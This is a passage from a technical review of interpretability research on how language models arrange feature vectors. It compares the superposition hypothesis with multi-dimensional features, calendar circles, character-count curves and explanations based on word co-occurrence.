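(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature's value, which is large when the feature is usually zero and occasionally far from it. When every importance is 1 and k is 3, this is exactly twice the loss of the linear network, so sharing dimensions gains nothing. Above 3, representing features counts for more than avoiding interference, and sharing pays. For a feature that is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between −a and a, the kurtosis is 1.8 divided by the probability that it is active, and it passes 3 once the feature is active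 on fewer than 60 percent of inputs.

Sparsity therefore leads to superposition here too, but not to polytopes. The loss squares each overlap, so a negative overlap raises the loss as much as a positive one of the same size, and digons have no special advantage. Scherlis and colleagues also show that the loss depends only on each feature vector's length and capacity (also called dimensionality), so any two arrangements with the same lengths and capacities have the same loss, whether or not they are regular.

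They ran experiments comparing their network with the original one, using square, ReLU and GeLU activation functions (GeLU is a smooth relative of ReLU). As one feature became more important, its capacity in their network rose smoothly from 0 to 1, while in the original network it stayed near 1/2, the value for a digon, over a wide range. Their network showed the same general pattern with all three functions, which suggests that the task matters as well as the activation function. However, Sachan reports in his comment on Elhage and colleagues' paper that some activation functions seemed to produce more sharing than others.

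Elhage and colleagues found something similar when they trained a network to compute the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons, instead of just storing its inputs, with separate weights for writing and reading. Because the ReLU now acted on each neuron, features lined up with particular neurons instead of pointing in arbitrary directions. The network still used superposition when features were sparse. In one recurring pattern, a neuron stored one feature with a weight of 2 and another with a weight of −1/2, and read them with weights of 1/2 and 2. The first feature therefore interfered with the second much more than the reverse, and another neuron suppressed the resulting error. Language models contain layers of neurons like these, so the original polytopes are a better analogy for the activation vectors that pass between layers, which have no special directions.

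The shapes also depend on the toy model's loss function, which penalises false readings of absent features. If the loss counted only errors on features that are present, then with one active feature every arrangement of unit vectors would have zero loss, even without a ReLU and even with a hundred features in one plane. Such a loss would suit a network that only has to pick out the strongest feature, because with distinct vectors of equal length the active feature always has the largest reading. A network that computes with several features at once also has to distinguish absent features from present ones, so some penalty on false readings is realistic, but it need not have the toy model's exact form.

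Even with the original task and loss, the toy model does not always produce clean shapes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection of informal research notes, contains a longer version of Henighan and Olah's comment on competition between features. They define "feature pressure" as the number of features the network would ideally represent, divided by the number of dimensions. In some settings, clean polytopes appear only when the pressure is high or training is long. This puzzled them because the network ignores many of the competing features. They guess that these features add noise even when their vectors are very short, or that the network uses them after all.

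This last result counts against the view that language models should lack polytopes. A language model has a very large number of possible features for each dimension and trains for a long time. If these two factors were all that mattered, its polytopes should be cleaner than the toy model's.

### What the toy model predicts for related features

If polytopes are only the uniform case, the toy model should still get the correlated case right. It predicts clusters in a sense, since features that occur together point in similar directions, but only when the network has no room to make them perpendicular. It is hard to know how much room a language model with thousands of dimensions has for any given group of features. Right angles, small angles and a single merged direction would all be compatible with the toy results, which makes the view difficult to refute. Shi and colleagues similarly conclude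 that correlation alone does not determine the geometry, which also depends on the training objective and on how the features are distributed.

The weekdays are a sharper test. A single word names at most one weekday, so at the level of words the seven features are anti-correlated, and the toy model would avoid positive overlaps between them. With six dimensions, it could arrange them as a regular simplex, in which every pair of days has an overlap of −1/6. On an evenly spaced circle, each day has an overlap of 0.62 with the day before and the day after. A toy network with only two dimensions available might be forced to arrange the days as a seven-cornered polygon, but nothing would favour putting Monday next to Tuesday rather than Friday, because the seven days are interchangeable in its data. Weekdays may well occur together within a paragraph, which would favour positive overlaps, but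 calendar order would still require neighbouring days to be more closely related in the data than distant ones.

Olah and Josh Batson tried building such an order into the data. Their experiment, which they call extremely preliminary, is also among the notes from Anthropic. They kept the toy network but arranged many features around a circle. Each input picked a random point on the circle and activated the features near it, and they varied how near a feature had to be to activate. They report "emergent discretization", in which the network represents the circle through separate units instead of continuously, though they suspect that at the finest scale training had failed to find the best solution.

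The assumption of independent features can therefore explain why weekdays don't form a simplex, but the order of the days needs another explanation. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the weekday circle as evidence that the positions of features carry information that superposition doesn't explain.

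## The view that the superposition hypothesis is incomplete

Some researchers conclude from results such as the weekday circle that the superposition hypothesis is incomplete. In a moderate version of this view, networks pack many sparse features into few dimensions, but some features fill a plane or a larger subspace instead of lying along one direction. In a stronger version, the positions of feature vectors carry information that near-orthogonal packing does not explain.

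### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) set out the moderate version in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of numbers to each input on which it is active. A feature that assigns two numbers is two-dimensional. Because two unrelated features can be combined into one list, the definition also needs a test of whether the numbers belong together.

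The test is whether rotating and shifting the axes can split the feature into two simpler parts. If the parts are statistically independent, the feature is separable. An example is the latitude and longitude of a place, assuming that one gives no information about the other. If the parts are never active together, the feature is a mixture. An example is the breed of a dog, with a separate axis for each breed, so that every dog has a non-zero value on exactly one axis. A feature is irreducible if no choice of axes makes it separable or a mixture.

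Points spread evenly around a circle pass the test. If the radius is 1 and the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8, so the coordinates are not independent. Rotating the axes does not make them independent, because the circle has the same shape after any rotation. The points also do not collect on a line, as they would if simpler features were active at different times.

Real data rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. The separability index is the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates under any rotation. The mixture index is the largest share of the points that fits into a thin, flat slice of the space. Seven isolated points on a circle are a mixture under the strict definition, since a line through two of them contains 29 percent of the data. But if a model arranged the days of the week like the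 dog breeds, at the corners of a simplex, a flat slice could contain six of the seven, or 86 percent. The mixture index therefore depends on how a model arranges a concept rather than on what the concept means.

Engels and colleagues used both measures to rank 1,000 clusters of dictionary features from GPT-2. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They found few other multi-dimensional features that they could interpret. They do not know whether such features are rare, lie mostly in more than two dimensions, or were missed by their method.

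### The two hypotheses side by side

Engels and colleagues restate the superposition hypothesis of 2022 and then change it as little as possible:

| | One-dimensional hypothesis | Multi-dimensional hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Activation vector | Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ | Σᵢ Vᵢfᵢ |
| Value of a feature, fᵢ | One number | A short list of numbers |
| Location of a feature | A vector vᵢ | A subspace, spanned by the columns of a matrix Vᵢ |
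| Number of features | Far more than the dimensions | Far more than the dimensions |
| Sparsity | Each feature is zero on most inputs | Each feature is zero on most inputs |
| Overlap between features | At most δ for any two feature vectors | At most δ for any two unit vectors from different subspaces |
| What counts as one feature | Not specified | Only an irreducible feature |

They call the multi-dimensional hypothesis stricter, although it allows features to be planes. Any activation that fits the new hypothesis also fits the old one, because a two-dimensional feature can always be rewritten as two one-dimensional features along perpendicular axes. The new hypothesis also requires that numbers which belong together count as a single feature.

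The definition of a feature therefore determines whether the weekday circle contradicts the one-dimensional hypothesis. If each weekday is a feature, neighbouring days overlap by 0.62, far more than any small δ allows. If the features are the two axes of the circle, the circle is consistent with the hypothesis, but neither axis has a meaning by itself.

Planes also take up more room than lines. Engels and colleagues proved that the number of nearly orthogonal subspaces that fit in a network still grows exponentially with its width d. Their lower bound has an exponent proportional to d/k² for subspaces of k dimensions, so going from lines to planes cuts the guaranteed exponent to a quarter. Their upper bound is much higher, and the actual growth rate could be anywhere between the two. If it is near the lower bound, a network can fit many more features by keeping each one in as few dimensions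 as possible. That might be one reason to store the seven weekdays in a plane rather than in the six dimensions of a simplex.

### Mendel's argument from position

The stronger version of the view comes from Jake Mendel, who had earlier worked on the toy model with Chen and colleagues. In a June 2024 post for Apollo Research, he imagines one researcher trying to explain an activation space to another. The first lists what every feature means and when it is active, and adds that the feature vectors can point in any nearly orthogonal directions. If the superposition hypothesis were complete, the second researcher could use this description to build a replacement space that worked just as well. Mendel thinks the replacement would be much less useful to the model, even if autoencoders were perfect, because the location of each vector matters. The first researcher could fix this by sending the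 autoencoder's full table of directions, but a huge table of numbers that nobody understands would not explain the space.

Mendel did not carry out this thought experiment. A fair test would require retraining the later layers, because any rearrangement would disrupt weights that had adapted to the old positions. He also supports his view with evidence that feature vectors are not placed at random. Weekdays and months lie in order on their circles, UMAP plots put related features together, and a feature in a small dictionary often splits into several similar ones in a larger dictionary. The calendar order is the strongest of these three pieces of evidence, because UMAP does not preserve angles well and an autoencoder may cause some of the splitting itself.

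Mendel considers three ways the theory could develop. There may be no general theory, only a separate explanation for each circle or tetrahedron. Another set of concepts might supplement superposition by describing where the vectors go. A tree of general and specific features is one candidate, though he doubts that a tree could explain a circle. Or a new theory might replace superposition, which he thinks is quite likely. To show how, he imagines a space in which the distance between two sentences measures their difference in meaning. A sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about boats and sentences about other blue things. An autoencoder might then find "blue" and "boat" features because the sentences form clusters, even though the space was not built from those features.

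A later review, published with the post, agrees with Mendel's conclusion but objects to the concession that a more careful description might include the correlations between features. The reviewer calls this "giving the entire game away", because the correlations nearly determine the vectors. That is true if "correlations" means the overlaps between feature vectors, since the matrix of those overlaps (the Gram matrix) fixes the shape. If it means how often features occur together in text, the concession is much smaller, because getting from those frequencies to a circle would still take a theory of training.

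### How surprising the calendar order is

Mendel's point is about the order of the days, not the circle. Seven evenly spaced points form a regular heptagon, which is a uniform polygon. Each corner's overlaps with the other six are 0.62, −0.22 and −0.90, each occurring twice. Their squares add up to 2.5, so each corner has a dimensionality of 1/(1 + 2.5), or 2/7. Chen and colleagues found that the heptagon is a critical point of the toy model, and they conjecture that the regular polygon with twelve corners is another. The toy model's mathematics therefore allows both shapes, even if training would seldom reach them.

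With Monday fixed at one corner, the other six days can fill the remaining corners in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 ways. Each arrangement has a mirror image with the same neighbours, so there are 360 distinct orders. The same calculation for twelve months gives 39,916,800 / 2 = 19,958,400.

All of these orders have the same loss in the uniform toy model because, as Chen and colleagues note, swapping feature vectors along with their biases leaves the loss unchanged. Each feature's dimensionality also stays the same, because it depends on the total squared overlap and not on which features overlap. If the toy model did arrange the days of the week in a heptagon, they would be in calendar order about one time in 360. For the months the chance is one in twenty million, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

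Arithmetic would narrow the order of the weekdays on the circle to three options. A network can add days by rotating a circle if every one-day step is the same rotation. Only three of the 360 possible orders satisfy this: the calendar order, one in which neighbours are two days apart, and one in which they are three days apart. Small networks do use such scrambled circles. In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. The network placed the numbers on two circles, with frequencies of 10 and 19, so that neighbours are 16 apart on the first circle and 14 apart on the second. A language model that had learned the weekday circle only for arithmetic could have ended up with a similarly scrambled order. The calendar order found in language models suggests that how closely related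 neighbouring days are also matters.

### Distance within a concept

If relatedness matters, a theory should explain how it determines the angles between feature directions. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose such a theory in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*. They treat a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between each pair. Dates of the year, for example, form a circle, and the distance between two dates is the number of days between them by the shorter route. A feature that is only ever present or absent has a single value. The activation vector is still a sum over the features present, and each feature contributes a strength multiplied by a direction that varies with the feature's value.

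They assume first that every value has its own direction and that the direction changes continuously with the value. Values that lie on a circle must then form a loop in activation space, and a range of years must form a curve that doesn't cross itself. Seven separate weekdays need only form seven distinct points.

They also assume that, for values close together, the cosine similarity between their directions falls as the squared distance grows. Two unit vectors with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart, so if two values are a small distance s apart and their cosine is 1 − as², for some constant a, their vectors are √(2a) × s apart. Small steps in activation space are therefore proportional to small steps within the concept. A longer path is a chain of small steps, so the length measured along the curve is also proportional to distance within the concept, however much the curve bends. The straight-line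 distance between two remote points need not be proportional to their distance within the concept.

Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in a text-embedding model from OpenAI, which turns whole texts into vectors, and on years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. To estimate distance along each curve, they linked every point to its nearest neighbours and added up the lengths of the links. The years were in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart to match the calendar. They then measured each year by the logarithm of its distance from 2019, when GPT-2 came out. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. Distances on that scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve. For dates, the correlation using ordinary circular distance was 0.97, while the fit for colours was weaker.

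The logarithmic scale is plausible, but they chose it after the ordinary scale had failed, so the 0.99 is more a fit than a prediction. For dates and colours, they first had to reduce the vectors to a few principal components, and they say that the discarded components often have clear structure too. They warn that a single wrong link between neighbours can badly distort the distances, and that they often have to remove links by hand. They derive the geometry from the assumption that similar values get similar directions, but they do not show that training produces such directions.

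It does suggest why the curves bend through more dimensions than they seem to need. A simple arc is enough if a later layer only has to read a value off the curve with a weighted sum, but the curve needs more dimensions if the layer also has to read the value's square or cube. Modell and colleagues found this kind of bending in Mistral 7B, whose weekday and month circles wave up and down in a third dimension that a flat plot doesn't show.

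### Counting characters on a curve

The most detailed study of such a curve concerns line breaks. Much of the text language models learn from has lines of limited width, so a model has to predict when the next word will no longer fit. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then looked in the model's activations for the number of characters since the last break.

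After the second layer, a weighted sum of the activations accounted for 98.5 percent of the variance in the count. The model still represented the count along more than one direction. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variance. If the counts share those dimensions equally, each has 0.04 of a dimension, compared with 0.5 for a feature in a digon.

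Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary features along the curve, each active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. The ranges overlap, and they widen as the count grows. Usually two features are active at once, and combining all ten reproduces the whole curve with slight kinks. The structure is therefore both a set of sparse directions and a continuous curve, and the researchers use both descriptions.

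They also checked that the model uses the curve. Removing the six dimensions had a large effect on its predictions only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the current line had 42 characters and the next word was too long to fit. Replacing the part of the activation inside the six dimensions with the average for a different character count changed whether the model predicted a line break.

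They explain the curve's shape as a trade-off between capacity and resolution. With 150 perpendicular directions, the model could easily tell every count apart, but it would use up 150 dimensions. With one direction, it would need a longer vector for every additional character. The vectors for high counts would become very long, and normalisation, which rescales activations, would remove much of the difference in length. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps all the vectors at a similar length, and its bends keep nearby counts distinguishable.

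The bends produce a pattern in the Gram matrix, which Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The overlap between two counts is positive when they are close, negative when they are further apart, and positive again when they are further apart still. To find the cause, the researchers started with an ideal pattern of 150 vectors around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. Ringing appeared when they kept only the five dimensions that best preserve this pattern. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. In three dimensions, the points settled into a curve like the seam of a baseball, which resembles the shapes that Modell and colleagues found for colours, years and dates.

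The toy model of superposition has the repulsion but not the attraction. Adding attraction between neighbours turns separate points into an ordered curve, and limited room makes the curve ripple. Superposition is still part of this explanation, since Gurnee and colleagues interpret ringing as interference between the features along the curve. However, the simulation does not explain the order, because the researchers chose which points attract each other. That choice is easy to justify for a character count, because confusing 41 characters with 42 rarely affects a line break, while confusing 41 with 90 usually would, but it is less obvious why a model would benefit from confusing Monday with Tuesday.

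### Whether a plane is still linear

Chris Olah, one of the researchers behind the original toy model, answered Engels and colleagues in the July edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He admits that the 2022 definition of a linear representation combined two claims, first that every feature is one-dimensional, and second that features combine by addition and become stronger by scaling. Olah considers the second much deeper, because researchers could adapt most interpretability methods to planes but would have to go "back to the drawing board" if features did not combine by addition. The weekday circle contradicts only the first claim. Engels and colleagues agree, and say they call their features non-linear only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

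Addition and scaling still rule some shapes out. If scaling a vector changes only the strength of a feature, then points on a circle or curve that differ in meaning must lie in different directions from zero. Lee and colleagues cite an exception in recurrent networks, an older design than current language models use. These networks store a token's position in concentric layers, so the length of the vector carries meaning.

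Olah also doubts that there is always a fact about whether something is one multi-dimensional feature or several one-dimensional ones. A plane full of rays can be described either way. He suggests that the multi-dimensional description is more natural if the values are continuous, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lies between Tuesday and Wednesday. Without intermediate values, the moderate version may be mainly a better way to group the same vectors rather than a different theory of them.

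### What an extended hypothesis has to predict

If features can have any dimension, the superposition hypothesis can easily accommodate a circle, a simplex or a helix after someone has found it. Lee and colleagues argue that a testable claim of linearity has to specify one feature, one model, one layer, one set of inputs and the error allowed. It should also state whether the model uses the information or the activations merely contain it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that researchers must specify which representations they regard as the same. For the years in GPT-2, for example, the ordinary and logarithmic scales fit equally well if stretching a curve makes no difference, but only the logarithmic scale fits if distances matter.

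By these standards, the multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis predicts little about shape. It requires different features to be nearly orthogonal and each feature to be irreducible, so a circle of weekdays in scrambled order would satisfy it as well as one in calendar order. Modell and colleagues predict more, if they fix the distance in advance. Gurnee and colleagues give the most specific account, since in their simulation the ringing grows when the points have more dimensions or when fewer neighbours attract each other. Researchers could check that pattern in other models and for other quantities.

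Mackey and colleagues offer a test that does not require knowing the features beforehand. When a one-dimensional feature becomes stronger, the activation moves along its own direction. When a feature lies on a circle centred on zero, changing its value moves the activation around the circumference, at right angles to the activation's own direction. They therefore split each activation into a part along the directions in which nearby activations vary and a part perpendicular to them. They tested this on a small network that had to add modulo 53 and reproduce a sparse list of eight numbers. Keeping only the first part preserved the list but reduced addition to chance, and keeping only the perpendicular part did the reverse.

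In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, most of the interpretable content was in the part attributed to one-dimensional features. This seems to favour the original hypothesis, with curved features as exceptions, but the test detects a circle only if its radius is fixed. If the feature also varies in strength, the circle becomes a filled disc or a cone, and the activation again lies along a direction in which the data vary. Engels and colleagues describe their weekday, month and year features as cones, so the test could classify even these as one-dimensional.

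## The view that correlations in text set the geometry

Calendar order may come from the text that language models learn from. A passage that mentions January is more likely to mention February than August, and the uniform toy model had no such correlations in its data. Two papers from early 2026 try to explain feature geometry by these correlations. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, 2026) train the toy network of 2022 on lists of words from real text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) derive circles mathematically from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Both groups obtain the months in calendar order, but they disagree about whether a network has to be short of dimensions for the circle to form.

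### Real word lists in the toy network

Prieto and colleagues use the same network as Elhage and colleagues, but train it on text from Wikipedia. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and has one number for each of 10,000 common words, 1 if the word appears and 0 if it does not. The training data consist of about 1.6 million such inputs. Each word counts as a feature, so the researchers know the true features, as in the original toy model, but the correlations between them come from real text.

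### Interference that helps

Before the ReLU, the network's reading for feature i is

‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xⱼ + bᵢ.

The middle term is the interference. If the features are independent, the other values xⱼ carry no information about xᵢ, so the interference can only cause errors. If the features are correlated, the other values do carry information about xᵢ, and overlaps of the right size make the reading of xᵢ more accurate. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

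Its simplest case is the merged pair from the original toy experiments. If the two features always have the same value, both readings are exact, and half of each reading comes from its own feature and half from the other.

The same thing can happen around a circle. Suppose the values of twelve month features, measured from their averages, always follow a sine wave over the year, with any height and any peak time. Two numbers describe such a wave, so two dimensions are enough to store it. The best feature vectors point to the corners of a regular twelve-sided polygon, and each has a squared length of 1/6. When the wave peaks in January, one-sixth of the value read back for January comes from January's own feature and five-sixths comes from the other eleven months.

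This is PCA described in terms of individual features. If m principal components capture all the variation in the data, a linear network with m dimensions uses interference to reconstruct every feature exactly. Real text only comes close to this condition, and the leftover variation still causes harmful interference. A ReLU and a negative bias can partly filter out this harmful interference, so one network can use both mechanisms.

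The two mechanisms require weights of different sizes. To filter out interference and still read a feature at full strength, the network needs a vector of length about one for that feature, so the squared lengths of n represented features add up to about n. In the PCA solution, they add up to only m, the number of dimensions. In the example, the total is 12 × 1/6 = 2 for the circle, while it would be 12 for six digons. With 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, the total would be about 1,000 for the PCA solution and 10,000 for filtering. Weight decay, a common training technique that continually shrinks the weights, in effect penalises this total, so it favours the PCA solution. These totals are for ideal cases, though, and a network that filters interference can also lower its total by not representing rare words.

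Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in linear superposition if it overlaps with other features but a linear decoder can still recover nearly all its variance. It is in non-linear superposition if only a non-linear decoder can. Two independent features in a digon are in non-linear superposition because the best linear decoder recovers only half the variance of each.

### From a circle to digons

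In a small experiment, Prieto and colleagues placed twelve features on a circle and made each one more likely to be active the closer it was to a randomly chosen position. They trained networks with and without a ReLU at different numbers of dimensions. The linear network always learned the principal components. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement as the linear network. From six to ten dimensions it formed digons instead, and with twelve it gave every feature its own dimension.

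The change at six dimensions fits the original toy model, because six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve features can form digons. The features in each digon were anti-correlated, so they were rarely active together and the digons added little to the loss. When the experiment was repeated with features arranged on a figure of eight and on a sphere, the linear and ReLU networks again gave similar results in two and three dimensions and different results in higher dimensions.

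These artificial features are not sparse, since about four of the twelve are active at once on average. With the settings listed in the paper, the feature at the chosen position is active 95 percent of the time, its two neighbours 91 percent each, and the next two 62 percent each. Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlated pairs collapse into principal components when they are active often enough, so the small experiment extends their result from pairs to a circle. Evidence on whether the same happens with rarer features has to come from the experiments with real words.

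### Months, Beatles and clusters

In the Wikipedia lists, the correlations between months follow the calendar, and applying PCA directly to the twelve month entries gives a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle in the vectors of a ReLU network with 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed toward the months they occur with. In a second collection of web text, the days of the week also formed an ordered circle.

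A linear decoder recovered the months from this network with an R² of 0.98, accounting for 98 percent of their variance, and no two months were exactly orthogonal. The months therefore meet the definition of linear superposition. But the circle is only part of their geometry. A linear decoder could not recover twelve words that vary with any independence this accurately from a plane, so the month vectors must extend through about twelve dimensions. The calendar order is in the pattern of their overlaps, and a plot of the first two principal components shows that pattern but not how small the overlaps are.

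Individual words give more direct evidence that interference can help. When "Beatles" is the only word in the list, the network barely reconstructs it. In real lists, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames have R² values above 0.5, and in 81 percent of the lists that contain "Beatles", the other words improve its reconstruction. If those words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive. Similarly, "Christmas" alone produces an output of only 0.2, and words such as "December" raise it. When every month is present, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel.

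Words also formed clusters by topic, such as sports, proper names and sciences. The clusters were distinct in UMAP plots at 200 dimensions and weaker at 800, but they returned at 800 with weight decay. Two other plotting methods also showed clusters. UMAP preserves angles poorly, but the comparison between networks is still informative because the words and the plotting method stayed the same. The clusters included words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3. A network can therefore place a word near related words before it has enough dimensions to distinguish between them, so a meaningful position is weak evidence that the network represents the word accurately.

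Different groups of words lost their structure at different widths. The months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues used an R² threshold of 0.5 to classify the 522 most frequent words as being in linear superposition and 4,073 others as in non-linear superposition. The remaining words presumably reached the threshold with neither kind of decoder.

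These counts don't measure how many words rely on constructive interference. A frequent word with almost a dimension to itself is easy to recover linearly, and because trained vectors are hardly ever exactly orthogonal, it also counts as in linear superposition. The threshold of 0.5 is also awkward, because a linear readout recovers exactly that much from a digon of independent features.

### Circles that do not come from correlations

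Networks trained on modular addition also arrange numbers in circles, although every pair of numbers occurs equally often. Prieto and colleagues put these circles in a separate category, those produced by value-coding features. A value-coding feature records a quantity, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, along a direction, so that the quantity can be recovered with a weighted sum, whereas a presence-coding feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". Two value-coding features for the cosine and sine of the same angle produce a circle, whether or not the inputs are correlated.

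They tested the idea on two small networks. One received a pair of cities from the 1,000 largest in the United States and had to give the compass direction from one to the other, choosing among eight. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network nevertheless learned a map. A linear probe fitted to some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98. The other network added numbers modulo 113. In both networks, the authors first kept only the directions that encoded the values, which meant replacing more than 90 percent of the dimensions with their averages, and then removed only those directions:

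| Accuracy | City directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions kept | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Only the value-coding directions removed | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The networks therefore compute with these circles and maps. The word-list experiments do not test whether networks compute with the circle of months, which could be a by-product of compression.

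Prieto and colleagues suggest distinguishing the two kinds of circle by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the features occur together. This works when the inputs are uncorrelated, but it is inconclusive for months in a language model. Their correlations follow the calendar, and so do questions such as which month comes two months after November, so both explanations predict the same order. The distinction also matters for the dispute about one-dimensional features. If compression produces the circle, each month can still be an ordinary feature with its own direction. A value-coding feature fits the linear picture less well, because doubling a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle, or a value no angle has, instead of a stronger version of the same angle.

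### Deriving a circle from co-occurrence

Karkada and colleagues start from word embedding models, which are older and simpler than language models and give each word one fixed vector. The best known is word2vec. For every pair of words i and j, they compute

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two words occur near each other and PᵢPⱼ is how often they would do so by chance. The entry is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that occur together three times as often as chance predicts. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that word2vec comes close to minimising the squared difference between M and the Gram matrix of the word vectors. With enough dimensions, the two matrices are equal, provided that M has no negative eigenvalues. With fewer dimensions, the vectors keep the eigenvectors of M that have the largest eigenvalues. For word embeddings, this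 is the step from frequencies to vectors that was missing from the debate about the Apollo Research post.

The next assumption is a symmetry. How strongly two months are associated depends only on the interval between them, so January is to March as June is to August. The four seasons make a small example. Suppose each season has an entry of 1 with itself, 0.4 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

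| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| summer | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| autumn | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the matrix is circulant. When we multiply the matrix by (1, 0, −1, 0), a cosine wave sampled four times a year, the winter row gives 1 − 0 = 1, the spring row gives 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, and the other two give −1 and 0. The result is the same list, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1. The sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) is too, by symmetry. The other two eigenvectors are the constant list (1, 1, 1, 1), with an eigenvalue of 1.8, and the alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1), with an eigenvalue of 0.2.

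To get the word vectors, we scale each eigenvector to length one and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The cosine and sine then give these coordinates:

- winter (0.71, 0)
- spring (0, 0.71)
- summer (−0.71, 0)
- autumn (0, −0.71)

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The constant eigenvector shifts all four by the same amount, and this shift disappears when we subtract the average. The alternating eigenvector raises winter and summer by 0.22 in a third dimension and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, bending the circle into a saddle.

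If the association is the same in both directions, a circulant matrix has sine and cosine eigenvectors. A sine and cosine of the same frequency share an eigenvalue, so the result is a circle and not an ellipse. The slowest wave comes first because neighbours are more strongly associated than opposites. If neighbouring seasons were negatively associated, with entries of −0.4, the alternating wave would have the largest eigenvalue, 1.8.

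The vectors for the twelve months contain waves with one cycle a year, two cycles, three cycles and so on. In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Under that rule, the two-cycle waves have at least a quarter of the variance of the one-cycle waves, so the months never form a perfectly flat circle. The theory therefore accounts for the wavy circles that Modell and colleagues found in Mistral 7B. For historical years, which don't form a cycle, it predicts an open curve with similar ripples. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) extends the approach to hierarchies.

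Karkada and colleagues checked the predictions against word vectors computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia and against the activations of Gemma 2 2B, and the plots agree well. The predictions were right about the relative sizes of the waves but usually wrong about their absolute size, because the real matrix M has many negative eigenvalues. The agreement in shape is limited evidence that correlations in text cause the geometry, because any process that makes similarity depend only on the interval gives the same sine and cosine waves. One such process is the attraction between neighbours that Gurnee and colleagues simulated for character counts.

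Departures from the symmetry are more informative. The curve of years in the Wikipedia vectors has kinks at the two world wars, which a great many Wikipedia articles cover. The word "May" lies off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, it moves back toward the circle in later layers if the prompt makes clear that it refers to the month.

### Removing the co-occurrences of months

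Karkada and colleagues tested whether text statistics cause the circle by changing those statistics. They took the matrix M for 25,000 words, set every entry for a pair of months to zero, as though the months occurred together only by chance, and then computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their Gram matrix nearly matched the original values of the zeroed entries.

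Their explanation is that the months get their order from their associations with many other words that vary with the season. "Ski", for example, occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" occurs more often with August. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while deleting the month pairs changes only 144 of the matrix's 625 million entries. As a check, they built a much smaller matrix from the twelve months and ten seasonal words, again without the month pairs, and recovered the order of the months. The number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not work as substitutes.

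This robustness depends on the vectors having fewer dimensions than there are words. In the simplest version of the theory, vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole matrix would also reproduce the zeros, and the circle would disappear. The researchers edited a table of statistics and did not retrain a language model on edited text, so the result shows that the other words can preserve the circle in an embedding model. A transformer might use those words differently.

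### Whether the circle needs a tight bottleneck

Prieto and colleagues attribute the circle to compression. As the network gains dimensions, digons and then right angles replace the circle, unless weight decay keeps the weights small. Karkada and colleagues derive the circle for vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce M in full, so their theory doesn't require compression, although they note that fewer dimensions can make the geometry more robust to noise.

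The disagreement arises because the two models have different objectives. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its own input, so with unlimited dimensions its best Gram matrix is the identity matrix, in which every word is perpendicular to every other. A word embedding is trained to reproduce the associations between words, so with unlimited dimensions its Gram matrix is M, which contains the calendar's circular structure. Extra dimensions therefore remove the circle in the autoencoder but preserve it in the word embedding.

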